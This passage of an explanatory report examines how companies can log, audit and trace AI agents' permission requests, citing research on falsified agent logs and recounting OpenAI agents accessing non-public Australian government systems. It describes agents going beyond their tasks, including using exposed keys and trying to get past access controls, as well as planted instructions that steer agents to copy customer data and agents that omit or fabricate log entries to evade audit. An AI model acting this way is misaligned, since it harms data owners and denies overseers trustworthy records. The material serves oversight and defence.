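An agent might also leave out where the idea for a request came from. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A planted instruction that looks like useful advice may therefore be less likely to appear in the stated reason than one that looks dangerous.

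The software around the model can help by recording which documents the agent read before it made the request. An investigator could then search those documents for the customer count.

### Why a false reason can still be worth keeping

These problems are a good argument against granting access because an agent has given a persuasive reason, but a weaker one against recording the reason. Even a false reason can be useful evidence if the agent must state it before getting access and nobody can change it afterwards. An investigator can then compare it with the analyst's question and with what the agent then did.

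An agent that explains itself afterwards can fit the explanation to what happened. If it copied an entire backup, it could say that it needed the entire backup. A reason the agent gives beforehand is a prediction of what it will do, so later records can contradict it.

For the storage question, the agent might have to submit this before the analyst approves its access. The fields are illustrative, and no standard defines them:

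```json
{"event_id": "req-1", "trace_id": "t-71", "parent_id": "int-1",
 "timestamp": "09:03:02", "type": "permission_request",
 "actor": "cost-agent", "permission": "backups.read",
 "resource": "customer-db-backups/october-31.dump",
 "needs_to_find_out": "whether the file is compressed",
 "why_current_access_is_not_enough": "the list shows only sizes",
 "amount_needed": "first 1 MB",
 "next_step": "report the answer to the analyst"}
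```

An investigator could compare each part with a different record:

| What the agent said | Where to check | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| It needs to know whether the file is compressed | The analyst's question | Nothing directly, since compression affects storage costs |
| The list shows only sizes | The file list it had already received | The list also showed the compression format |
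| It needs the first 1 MB | The storage service's records | It downloaded the whole file |
| It will report to the analyst | Its later calls | It sent data to an outside address |

Suppose the agent was following a planted instruction to copy the customer database. Its stated reason fits the analyst's question, so reading the reason would not reveal the attack. But the agent can't copy the database by reading 1 MB, and downloading the rest would contradict its stated reason. If the reason had mentioned a customer count instead, comparing it with the analyst's question could have flagged the request before the agent opened anything.

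Some contradictions will be ordinary mistakes. If cloud agents contradicted their stated decisions as often as Wang's poker players did, 10,000 harmless requests would produce between 70 and 180 contradictions. A company would need software to find them and people to look into them, as the hospitals did.

If every part matched, the investigator would know that the agent had done what it said, but not whether it had needed to. The first megabyte of a database backup could still contain customer records. Knowing the stated reason, the agent's engineers could at least ask whether the agent could check the compression without reading those records.

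## What an auditor can prove from the records

An auditor usually starts with a claim the company has made about its agent, such as "it opens customer backups only with a person's approval", and checks whether the records support it. Laws and security frameworks influence which records exist, and although most require a company to log what happened, very few require it to log the reason.

### What the rules require

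Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor how it operates in use. These requirements don't mention recording a reason for each access. The article specifies what the logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognizes people from a distance by features such as their faces. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

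The Act comes closest to requiring a reason when police use such a system on recorded material to find a suspect. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police usually need authorization from a judge or a similar authority. They must also limit each use to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence, and document it in the police file. An auditor could then compare each search with the offence meant to justify it. The two articles contain no similar rule for an agent that opens a company's backups.

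Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires companies that provide high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same requirement for companies that use these systems.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that only reports storage costs probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

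*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability, not system designs. A company might therefore meet the logging duty with an ordinary event log. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that such a log may satisfy part of Article 12 but fail to show that people could oversee the system effectively, which Article 14 requires. In the storage example, a `GetObject` entry would record that the agent read the file, but not whether anyone could have stopped it.

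NIST, the US standards agency, publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal systems that many private companies also use. Its AU-3 control says an audit record should contain the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved, but doesn't list the reason for the event. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points to two other controls that matter for agents. AU-9 requires a company to protect audit records from unauthorized changes and deletion, and AC-5 requires it to divide sensitive duties between people. Together they suggest that the team running an agent shouldn't also control the only log of what it did.

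Some sector rules require reasons, but usually for something other than access. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, but doesn't require a reason for each access. However, if a patient asks for a list of certain disclosures of their records to outsiders, the hospital must briefly state the purpose of each disclosure.

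US credit law requires lenders to tell people the main reasons they were refused credit. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) argues that if an agent's actions affect such a decision, the audit trail must be good enough to reconstruct those reasons, including which documents contributed which factors. This required recording the messages between agents, because records of model calls weren't enough. The reasons would explain why the lender refused credit, but not necessarily why the agent opened a particular file.

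NIST and Singapore have begun to address agents directly. According to *Authorization Architectures*, a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre observed that companies' audit systems weren't designed for agents that delegate to other agents. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has gone further with its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which reached version 1.5 in May 2026. The framework recommends logging agents' planning and reasoning so that people can verify them, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site. This is the closest any of these documents comes to requiring a record of an agent's stated reason, but a model's written reasoning can omit what actually influenced the model.

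### Claims that records can settle

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, propose a method for working out which records would prove a particular statement about an agent. None of the rules described above specifies this. They call a claim auditable if the company has specified four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

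"Our agent is safe" fails this test before the auditor has opened a single log. The claim about customer backups could pass if the company rewrote it like this:

| What the claim must specify | Possible entry for the storage example |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Backup policy, version 2: before an agent reads a customer backup, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the file |
| Actions and period | Every read of a file in `customer-db-backups` by the company's agents, 1–30 November |
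| Records and writers | CloudTrail data events, written by AWS; the grant log, written by the authorization server; the agents' own logs |
| Decision rule | Match every read in CloudTrail to a grant that was valid at the time |

The read described earlier would contradict this claim, even though the analyst approved it. Her approval gave the cost agent `backups.read`, which covers every backup, but the policy requires a grant that names the file. The company might reasonably decide that its policy was too strict, but it could change the policy only for future months and couldn't reinterpret it for November.

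Zhao and colleagues adapted the method from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner, often an accountant, checks a statement and reports on it. Before accepting the work, the practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence. The method leaves out other parts of a professional engagement, such as sampling and the auditor's independence, so its verdicts aren't formal audit opinions.

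For a claim that every action followed a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

- Supported, if there is evidence that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each action followed the policy.
- Contradicted, if the records establish that at least one of those actions broke the policy.
- Undecidable, in all other cases. The auditor must then name the missing record.

### One claim about emails

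Zhao and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with an invented case and did not run an agent to test it. In the case, a firm's agent summarizes documents in a folder and emails them to people. The firm says that "a person approves every external email" but names no policy, period or records.

The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 followed version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant from the authorization server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient. The claim is narrower than the firm's original statement because it excludes emails without attachments.

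The auditor has three logs. The agent writes the first, the authorization server writes the second, and the third comes from a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. The gateway calculates the hash of each attachment itself, so the hash doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

| What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step but let it email any address | Undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
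| For email `tx-19`, a person's approval at 10:02:11 and delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and hash in all three logs | This email followed the policy |
| For `tx-23`, a confirmation in the agent's chat window and a delivery record, but no grant in the server's log | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| For `tx-31`, no grant in the agent's log, and no server log for that hour because the firm lost it while moving its storage | Undecidable for this email |
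| A signed agent log that lists three emails, and a gateway log that shows four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

P-7 requires a grant from the authorization server, but for `tx-23` the chat window only recorded a click. This finding doesn't show that the email was sent against the user's wishes, and she may well have clicked the confirmation deliberately.

The missing grant for `tx-31` doesn't prove that the email was a violation, because someone may have approved it during the hour for which the log was lost. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log separately, as a failure to keep records.

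In the last row, the agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. An auditor could tell which happened if the gateway recorded which program sent each email.

The verdict on March depends on the order of these events. P-7 lets a person approve a batch of documents in advance, so the grant for `tx-23` could have been made some time before the agent sent the email. If the lost hour had fallen in that period, the missing records might have included the grant, and `tx-23` would have been undecidable too. A company could therefore avoid an adverse finding by losing the right log, which is a good reason to report every lost log, even when the loss doesn't affect the verdict.

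### Why an agent's own log can't prove that nothing is missing

Zhao and colleagues identify three conditions that agents make harder to meet. The first is coverage, which requires evidence that the records include every relevant action. They prove that an agent's own log can't provide this evidence. Their proof uses a simple model in which the agent and the team running it write their own log and may leave things out, while other parties, such as the storage service, accurately record whatever passes through them.

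The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the storage agent reads two backups, *a* and *b*, with a valid grant for each, and logs both reads. In the second, it also reads a third backup, *c*, without a grant, and doesn't log that read.

| | What the agent read | What its log contains | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* | Yes |
| History 2 | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b* | No |

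An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same entries in both histories, so any fixed rule must give the same verdict in both. Only "undecidable" avoids an error, because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

The argument applies to any log, however detailed, because one more action could always have gone unlogged. But an auditor can distinguish the two histories using the storage service's log, which lists *a* and *b* in one and *a*, *b* and *c* in the other.

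An auditor needs much less evidence to prove a violation than to support the claim, which requires accounting for every read in the month. A single recorded read by the agent contradicts the claim if a complete grant log contains no grant for it, even if other records are missing.

The proof shows that independent evidence is necessary, but not that any particular log is sufficient. An agent might be able to bypass the gateway that is supposed to record its actions. For example, if it can run shell commands with a developer's credentials, those calls won't appear in the AWS MCP Server's log. CloudTrail would be a better choice for the backup claim because AWS writes it at the storage service, so it covers both routes if the company has turned on data events.

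The model also assumes that the agent's log may be missing some actions but never contains made-up ones. This is reasonable for a company that wants to look good, since it would gain nothing by inventing violations. The assumption is less safe if an attacker has taken over the agent or its software is faulty. An auditor would then also want an independent record of each alleged violation.

The second condition is that the approval covers the exact details of the action. Suppose the company's records show that the analyst approved "read a backup", but the policy requires approval of a particular file. The records would be the same whether she approved the October file or a different one, so the auditor couldn't call the claim supported. The authorization server has to record the filename with the approval. Even then, the record wouldn't show whether she understood what was in the file.

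The third condition is to check a log's completeness separately from its integrity (whether anyone has altered it). Tamper-evidence doesn't reveal entries that were never recorded, such as the one for read *c*, yet companies often offer tamper-evident logs as proof that their records are complete.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to six common claims. They deal with the claim about approvals in the email case, and another concerns evaluation scores. The other four are:

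| Claim | Minimum evidence | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one the company documented | Each run's records identify the model, tools and controls, and these match the versions in force | That the documentation covers all the controls |
| The company logs every external action | Each action, with details such as the recipient, matches an independent record, and the reverse | That no action avoided every recorded route |
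| The agent follows policy P | The policy's text and version, checked against records of the actions and approvals | Rules that depend on meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| The logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and hashes checked with another party's help, and entries compared with a record the agent doesn't write | That the log is tamper-proof, and events that no second record covers |

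The third row matters to any company that wants to prove its agent acted only for the user's purpose. An auditor can establish from the records whether the agent had a grant for a file. But whether opening a backup was a sensible way to answer a question about costs depends on what the question meant. The auditor could only report a judgment on that, or ask the company to turn it into a rule that can be checked against the records.

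### What hashes and signatures protect

In a hash chain, each log entry includes a hash of everything before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is the new entry and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. If someone changes the second entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the first mismatch.

Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate all the hashes, so the altered log will look valid. Deleting the last ten entries also leaves a valid chain. To detect either change, someone outside the company has to keep a copy of a recent hash, called a checkpoint. The auditor then checks that the log still produces the same hash at that point.

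A signature on a log entry, like one on a token, shows who made the statement but not whether it is true. Kainan and Hershman (2026) caution in *Agentic process evidence* that it also doesn't show whether the signer included every relevant fact. They work for JFrog, a software company, and propose signed statements that link an agent's coding sessions to the change it made. Each statement has an optional field for a short description of the intent behind the work. The signed wrapper in their design can't stop someone from deleting the whole statement. The paper doesn't report any results from using the design.

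A transparency log is a public list that people can add to but can't edit unnoticed, because outsiders monitor it. Sigstore, a system for signing software, uses one to record signatures. If an agent's signed records appeared in such a log, the company couldn't later replace one without leaving evidence, but it could still choose not to sign a record in the first place.

CloudTrail has its own protection, called log file validation:

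1. Every hour, CloudTrail creates a digest file with a hash of each log file it delivered in that hour.
2. The digest also contains the hash of the previous digest, which links the digests in a chain.
3. CloudTrail signs the digest with a private key that AWS holds, and stores it in the company's storage.
4. The company, or its auditor, runs a command that recalculates the hashes, checks the signatures and reports any files that have changed or disappeared.

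The company can't forge a digest because it doesn't have the key. An auditor can use CloudTrail to check the backup claim because AWS writes the log independently of the agent and the digests reveal later changes to it.

Validation covers only what CloudTrail logged. If the company never turned on data events, every log file could pass validation without containing any backup reads. The auditor should check that data events were on throughout November. CloudTrail records changes to that setting by default, so turning data events off, even for an afternoon, should have left a record.

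### The test with 28 false records

Zhao and colleagues support their third condition with an experiment from another preprint, *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Both report that a hash chain over the log that an agent's software kept about itself flagged none of 28 deliberate faults, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Dai and colleagues modified Aider, a coding assistant, so that it kept a hash chain over its own record and falsified that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the language model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed every check because nobody had changed the records after Aider wrote them.

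The outside log, which Dai and colleagues call a ledger, recorded all traffic between the software and the model, along with the processes the software started and the files it changed. A program compared the ledger with the agent's record, classing anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the record as a fabrication.

This was the easiest of their tests, as they acknowledge, because they knew in advance what was false. It shows clearly why the chain fails, but it isn't a good estimate of how well an outside log works. Their later tests used several coding agents and altered one part of each record:

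| Test | Altered records reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Records from runs with a second model | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exceptions named in advance, 1 of 115 with exceptions added later |
| Records from runs with a third model, with all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The exceptions cover text that an agent's software legitimately writes itself, such as an error message. The first row shows how much the false alarm rate can depend on these exceptions, so a company would need to work out its own list before relying on the comparison.

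Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to add falsehoods that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts that used newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. A stricter comparison caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one product.

Careful reading was a much less reliable way to find alterations than checking against a second record. Three people read each of the 115 altered records from the first set of runs, and at least two of the three spotted the alteration in 37% of them. The majority also wrongly judged 10% of unaltered records to be altered. The AI reader with the fewest false alarms spotted 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records.

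Some records were incomplete even though no one had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It lost tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with the third model, for this reason or because of an invalid argument. The researchers noticed the missing calls only because of the ledger.

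They also had a language model assess the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself, and a second model gave the same result for 15 of the 16.

A company could build something similar for a cloud agent by recording the traffic between the agent and its model, and using CloudTrail to record what the agent did. It would need both records. In another test, Dai and colleagues had software change a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the agent's record. The log of model traffic contained the false pass, but the log of processes exposed the change in all 11 cases. Similarly, a cloud agent's software could report to the model that it had only listed the backups, while the storage service's log would show that it had opened one.

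The ledger's comparison doesn't cover the prompts that the agent's software sends to the model, because no independent party has seen the user write them. One of the fabrications it missed was in a user prompt. This gap matters more for an intent-linked trail than for a coding agent. If the cost agent's software changed the analyst's question to "check the customer backups", the log of model traffic would contain the changed question, and every later record would appear to follow from it. To catch this, the chat application has to record what the analyst typed before the agent's software handles it.

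An auditor's trust in the outside log also depends on who runs it, because a company that controls both logs could rewrite both. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls and found that they matched the ledger exactly. Some providers may not keep or share such copies. Without them, an auditor comparing the logs can detect a faulty agent but not a company that has falsified both.

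### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

The records that make an audit possible also contain a lot of private information. The analyst's question about October is harmless, but another employee might ask an agent about a colleague's sick leave or paste in a customer's complaint. The agent's stated reason can repeat those details, and an independent log then creates a second copy. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, mainly because two agents rewrote their whole record at every step and the ledger kept each version. They estimate that it needed only 1.08 times as much space as the records.

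The trail also shows who asked what and when, so managers could use it to monitor their staff. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites earlier research in which keeping records for accountability raised surveillance concerns and met resistance. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. This notice covers the use of the system, but employees may also want to know who can read the logs.

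The six-month minimum makes it important to decide what to log. Article 26 covers the logs a system generates automatically, so if those logs contain complete prompts, the company may have to keep the prompts for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require complete prompts for most systems. A company could log the events and keep the prompts in a separate store with a shorter retention period, though it would need legal advice on whether that store counted as part of the logs.

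Zhao and colleagues recommend that an independent log keep only the information needed to apply the decision rule. In their email case, the mail gateway recorded a hash of each attachment, so an auditor could confirm, without reading the attachment, that the agent had sent the approved document.

The same approach could work for the analyst's question. The main trail would contain a hash of the question and a reference to the text, which stays in a restricted store:

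```json
{"event_id": "int-1", "trace_id": "t-71", "type": "interaction",
 "actor": "analyst",
 "text_hash": "b41f...9c",
 "text_ref": "restricted-store/int-1",
 "text_delete_after": "2027-05-31"}
```

Someone tracing a backup read to its task could follow the identifiers without seeing the question. An authorized investigator could retrieve the question's text and check it against the hash. The company could later delete the text without breaking a hash chain over the trail, because the chain covers only the hash.

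An ordinary hash does little to hide a short question. A colleague could guess "Why did storage spending rise in October?", hash it and see whether the result matched the recorded hash. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret value, which the company would keep from people who can read the trail.

Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving different people different views of the same record. An auditor might need the grants, policy versions and file names, while an engineer might need the full sequence of tool calls. A customer whose data was in the backup might need to know only what happened to it, who was responsible and how to object. Each view would carry the same action identifier so people could be sure they were discussing the same event.

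These measures limit what an auditor can prove later. Once the company has deleted the question, the auditor can't recover it from the hash. The auditor could still match reads to grants, but couldn't tell whether a question about costs had led to permission to read customer data. A company might therefore keep the text longer for tasks in which an agent opened sensitive files or asked for extra access. If a routine task later turned out to be important, though, the question behind it might already be gone.

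## Reconstructing an incident from linked records

An auditor can take weeks to check a claim about a past month. An investigator usually starts with something that has already gone wrong and needs to know quickly what to shut off. Suppose customer records from the 31 October backup appear on an outside website two days after the analyst asked her question. The company then has six things to find out:

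| Question | Where to look | Answer in the storage example |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent access? | The storage service's log | The file `october-31.dump` |
| Which agent was it? | The caller in the same log | The storage agent |
| Who was it working for? | The interaction record at the start of the trail | The analyst |
| Which grant allowed it? | The delegation and authorization records | Her approval of `backups.read` at 09:03:10 |
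| What else did that grant reach? | The grant's scope and expiry, and the log of what the agents did with it | Possibly every backup in the bucket |
| Which credentials should the company revoke? | The token records, and the contents of the files accessed | Any live tokens from that grant, and any passwords stored in the backup |

The fifth question has two answers, because a grant usually allows more than an agent does with it. If the bucket holds 200 backups and the log shows a read of one, the company can concentrate on that one. If the company never turned on logging for file reads, it has to treat all 200 as exposed. Expiry times also matter. The storage agent's delegation expired at 09:20, but the record of the analyst's approval has no expiry time, so the trail doesn't show whether or when the cost agent lost the permission.

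The last question covers more than the tokens that the agents used, which will probably have expired two days later. A database password inside the backup could still work, and anyone with the file could use it without going through the agent.

### Tracing back from the damage

The investigator knows which file leaked, but not which access leaked it:

1. Find every read of the file from its creation until the leak. Suppose there are three, by the storage agent, an engineer testing whether the backup could be restored, and a program that makes a nightly copy.
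2. Rule out any read that couldn't have supplied the leaked records, for example because it fetched only the first megabyte and the leaked customers are near the end of the file.
3. For each remaining read, follow the parent references to the delegation, the approval and the original request.
4. Compare that request with what the agent did.
5. List everything the agent read between receiving the request and opening the file.

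The parent references will probably lead to the analyst's question even if the agent was following an instruction planted in a billing document, so an investigator who stopped after the third step might blame her. The fifth step is the one that could reveal the document.

### Tracing forward from a token or an instruction

Sometimes the company learns of the cause first, such as a stolen token or an outsider's edit to a document its agents read, and needs to find everything that followed.

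For a token, the investigator looks up its identifier in the authorization server's records and lists the calls that services logged under it. The next step is to find any tokens that an agent obtained by exchanging the stolen one, and repeat the search for each of those. The parent references allow a similar search from a grant. This query starts with the analyst's approval and collects every action that descended from it:

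```sql
WITH RECURSIVE reached AS (
  SELECT * FROM records WHERE event_id = 'auth-2'
  UNION ALL
  SELECT r.* FROM records AS r
  JOIN reached AS p ON r.parent_id = p.event_id
)
SELECT event_id, resource FROM reached
WHERE type = 'action';
```

In the storage example, the search through the five records returns one action, the read of the October backup. If a thief found a password in that backup and used it to sign in somewhere else, the search would miss the sign-in because it would have no parent in the trail. The investigator has to open the backup, see which credentials were in it and start a new search for each.

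A planted instruction is harder to follow because it can affect several tasks, and each task has its own trace identifier. Suppose an outsider edited a billing document at 08:30, and the company's agents handled four tasks that morning:

| Task | What the agent read | What it produced afterwards | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| `t-66` | The document, at 08:10 | A cost table | Cleared, because it read the earlier version |
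| `t-71` | The document, at 09:01 | A summary called `october-costs` | Suspect |
| `t-80` | `october-costs`, at 11:00 | An email to the finance team | Suspect, because of the summary |
| `t-83` | Other billing data | A budget forecast | Cleared |

Searching for `t-71` would never turn up `t-80`. The only thing the two tasks share is the summary, so the investigator has to match file names and versions as well as trace identifiers. The procedure is to start with a set S₀ that contains only the edited document, and enlarge it in rounds:

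Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ W(Sₖ)

where W(Sₖ) is everything that agents wrote after reading something in Sₖ. The search ends when a round adds nothing. If an agent keeps notes from one task to the next, those notes count as something it wrote.

This method will usually flag too much work, since an agent can read a planted instruction and ignore it. If every task begins by reading a shared document that contains the instruction, nearly all of that day's work becomes suspect, and someone has to check which agents did anything it called for. The method can also miss affected work, because it depends on a log of what each agent read, and an agent's software may not keep one.

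### The same search without an identifier

Companies investigated incidents long before anyone proposed trace identifiers for agents, and they can do so here with a role name, a file name and a time. What changes is how much they have to guess:

| Step | With a trace identifier and parent references | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Find the read | Search the storage log for the file | The same |
| Find the request | Look up the identifier | List the requests the agent was handling at 09:03 and judge which one fits |
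| Find the grant | Follow the parent references | List the grants that covered the file at that time, of which there may be several |
| Find the task's other accesses | Search for the identifier | Collect the agent's calls from around that time and sort them by hand |
| Find what to revoke | Start from the grant and follow it forward | Revoke everything the agent holds, or accept the risk of missing something |

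The first row is the same in both columns, so the identifier doesn't help anyone notice the leak. Its value depends mostly on how many requests the agent is handling at once. If there are several, the one investigators are looking for might sound unrelated to backups.

When a company can't trace a permission to the task it was granted for, revoking all of the agent's access is often sensible, but it also stops the agent's work for everyone else. If the records link each permission to a task, the company can revoke access for the affected task alone.

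### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website that publishes totals for the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI confirmed in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites without authorization during internal training and evaluation. The request was in OpenAI's records and the files were on a server run by the agency Services Australia, so neither organization could reconstruct the whole incident from its own logs.

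Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline in Australian time, based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
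| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the access on 18 June and OpenAI's discovery on 11 August. Time zones could explain the difference in the access date, and perhaps the one in the discovery date. Between four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, it was still 18 June in universal time. Anyone combining two organizations' logs has to convert the timestamps to one time zone before comparing the order of events.

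OpenAI's records connected the access to a task. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. This request is the equivalent of the analyst's question, and it explains why the agent turned to the portal. But nothing in the request called for internal files, so a legitimate request is little evidence that the accesses that follow it are legitimate too.

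The government's side of the record was much weaker. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Access can go undetected because the server kept no useful log or because nobody looked at the log it kept. These problems have different remedies, and linked records would address neither unless somebody had a reason to search them.

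OpenAI's account of what the agent took also changed. In an email of 10 September, quoted by Information Age, OpenAI reported "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". But in a statement published on 28 September, it listed credentials among what the model had retrieved, according to both Anews and IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI may have found more as its review continued, or it may have used "credentials" in two senses, such as people's logins in the email and the server's own keys in the statement.

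Either way, the change affects the most urgent of the six questions. An agency that relied on the email would have had no reason to replace any passwords or keys, and could have left working ones in place for another 18 days. It is safer to replace every credential the agent could have read, then use the records to establish which ones it did read. The finding that the agent opened no patient records calls for similar caution. Both reports attribute it to OpenAI's own review, and a finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the log it is based on. Services Australia had begun a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and that investigation could check OpenAI's account against the server itself.

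A shared identifier could have made that comparison easier. The network software around OpenAI's agents could have added a run number and a contact address to each outgoing web request, and the portal could have copied both into its log. Services Australia could then have asked OpenAI about a particular run, and OpenAI could have supplied the exact period and requests to look for.

### The other Australian agencies

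OpenAI's statement covered three more agencies, and IT-Online's summary shows how differently the same kind of tracing can turn out:

- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve reporting settings and survey totals. OpenAI called it unclear how much of this should have been accessible, since that depends on the agency's own policies.
- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used a public mapping tool that supplies credentials to visitors' browsers. The system returned settings, job logs and website metadata.
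- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents fetched statistics through other companies' browsing and download services. Attempts to get around access controls failed, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public.

In the Victorian case, the investigators could establish what the agents retrieved but not whether retrieving it was a violation. Linking more records would not have settled that, because the investigators lacked a policy to judge the retrievals against.

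The other two suggest how an agency's own log could point to the wrong party. If every visitor's browser receives the same credentials, the credentials can't identify the agent. If the request arrives through a download service, the log may contain that service's address instead of OpenAI's. Each agency would then need OpenAI's records to answer the second question in the table, even if it had kept its own carefully.

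The failed attempts at the health institute are worth recording too. According to Information Age, the agent turned to the Medicare portal after it failed to get non-public data from the institute. The institute could have seen the refusals and the portal's operator could have seen the success, but only OpenAI was in a position to connect the two. A log of only successful accesses would not have shown that the agent tried the institute first.

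The list of four agencies turned out to be incomplete. On 2 October, OpenAI disclosed that a model had also gathered unpublished fire statistics from the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service. The state government believed this had also happened in June, but OpenAI told officials only the day before the disclosure, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*.

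A forward search from one damaged website will miss similar incidents that came from other tasks. According to Mint's *OpenAI is going month by month through rogue AI agent activity*, OpenAI was instead reviewing its agents' past activity month by month for cases in which they had gone beyond what it had asked. By Kwon's hearing on 6 October, the company had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about such incidents.

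### How much time linked records could save

The comparison of searches with and without an identifier is an argument from how the records fit together, and it doesn't measure how much faster or more accurate an investigation becomes. To measure that, researchers could give two groups of investigators the same incident, with the identifiers removed from one group's logs. They would time how long each group took to answer the six questions, and then calculate

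recall = affected files found / all affected files

precision = affected files found / all files the group called affected

Low recall would mean the group missed exposed files, and low precision would mean it raised alarms about files nobody touched. The test should include some logs with wrong identifiers, because a group that trusted those identifiers might finish sooner but make more mistakes. The experiment by Dai and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because it measured whether people and software noticed altered records, not whether they could trace an incident.

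The Medicare dates suggest where time might be saved. Of the 88 days between the access and the confirmed vulnerability, up to 54 passed before OpenAI documented the incident, and at least 29 more passed before it told anyone in Australia. Services Australia then took five days to confirm the vulnerability, including one day when the email was in an inbox that its staff checked once a day.

Linked records would have done little to shorten the first period, when nobody was looking, but they might have shortened the second. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because "we wanted to understand more of the facts", and some of those facts were answers to the six questions. He also called the delay a mistake and accepted that the company should have shared partial information sooner. OpenAI could have done so with the records it had.

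OpenAI's wider review shows how expensive searching after the fact can be. The company was going through about 50 petabytes of data using its own models and around 7,000 dedicated processors, and spending more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age. OpenAI expected the work to take months because of its scale and because it had to verify each case. Three months at that rate would cost more than $45 million. With a trace identifier, a reviewer could gather all the records of one run, but would still have to decide whether the agent had gone beyond its task.

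## Detecting out-of-pattern permission requests

OpenAI's review is looking for overreach months after it happened. A company can look for it much earlier, when an agent asks for a permission, by checking whether the request is unusual. That requires something to compare it with, and there are three obvious baselines:

| Baseline | What to ask | The cost agent's first request to read a backup |
|---|---|---|
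| The agent's own history | Has this agent asked for this before? | Never, in 2,000 requests |
| Agents doing the same task | Do other cost-reporting agents ask for it? | Rarely |
| The current user request | Does the analyst's question call for it? | Probably not, since file sizes would answer it |

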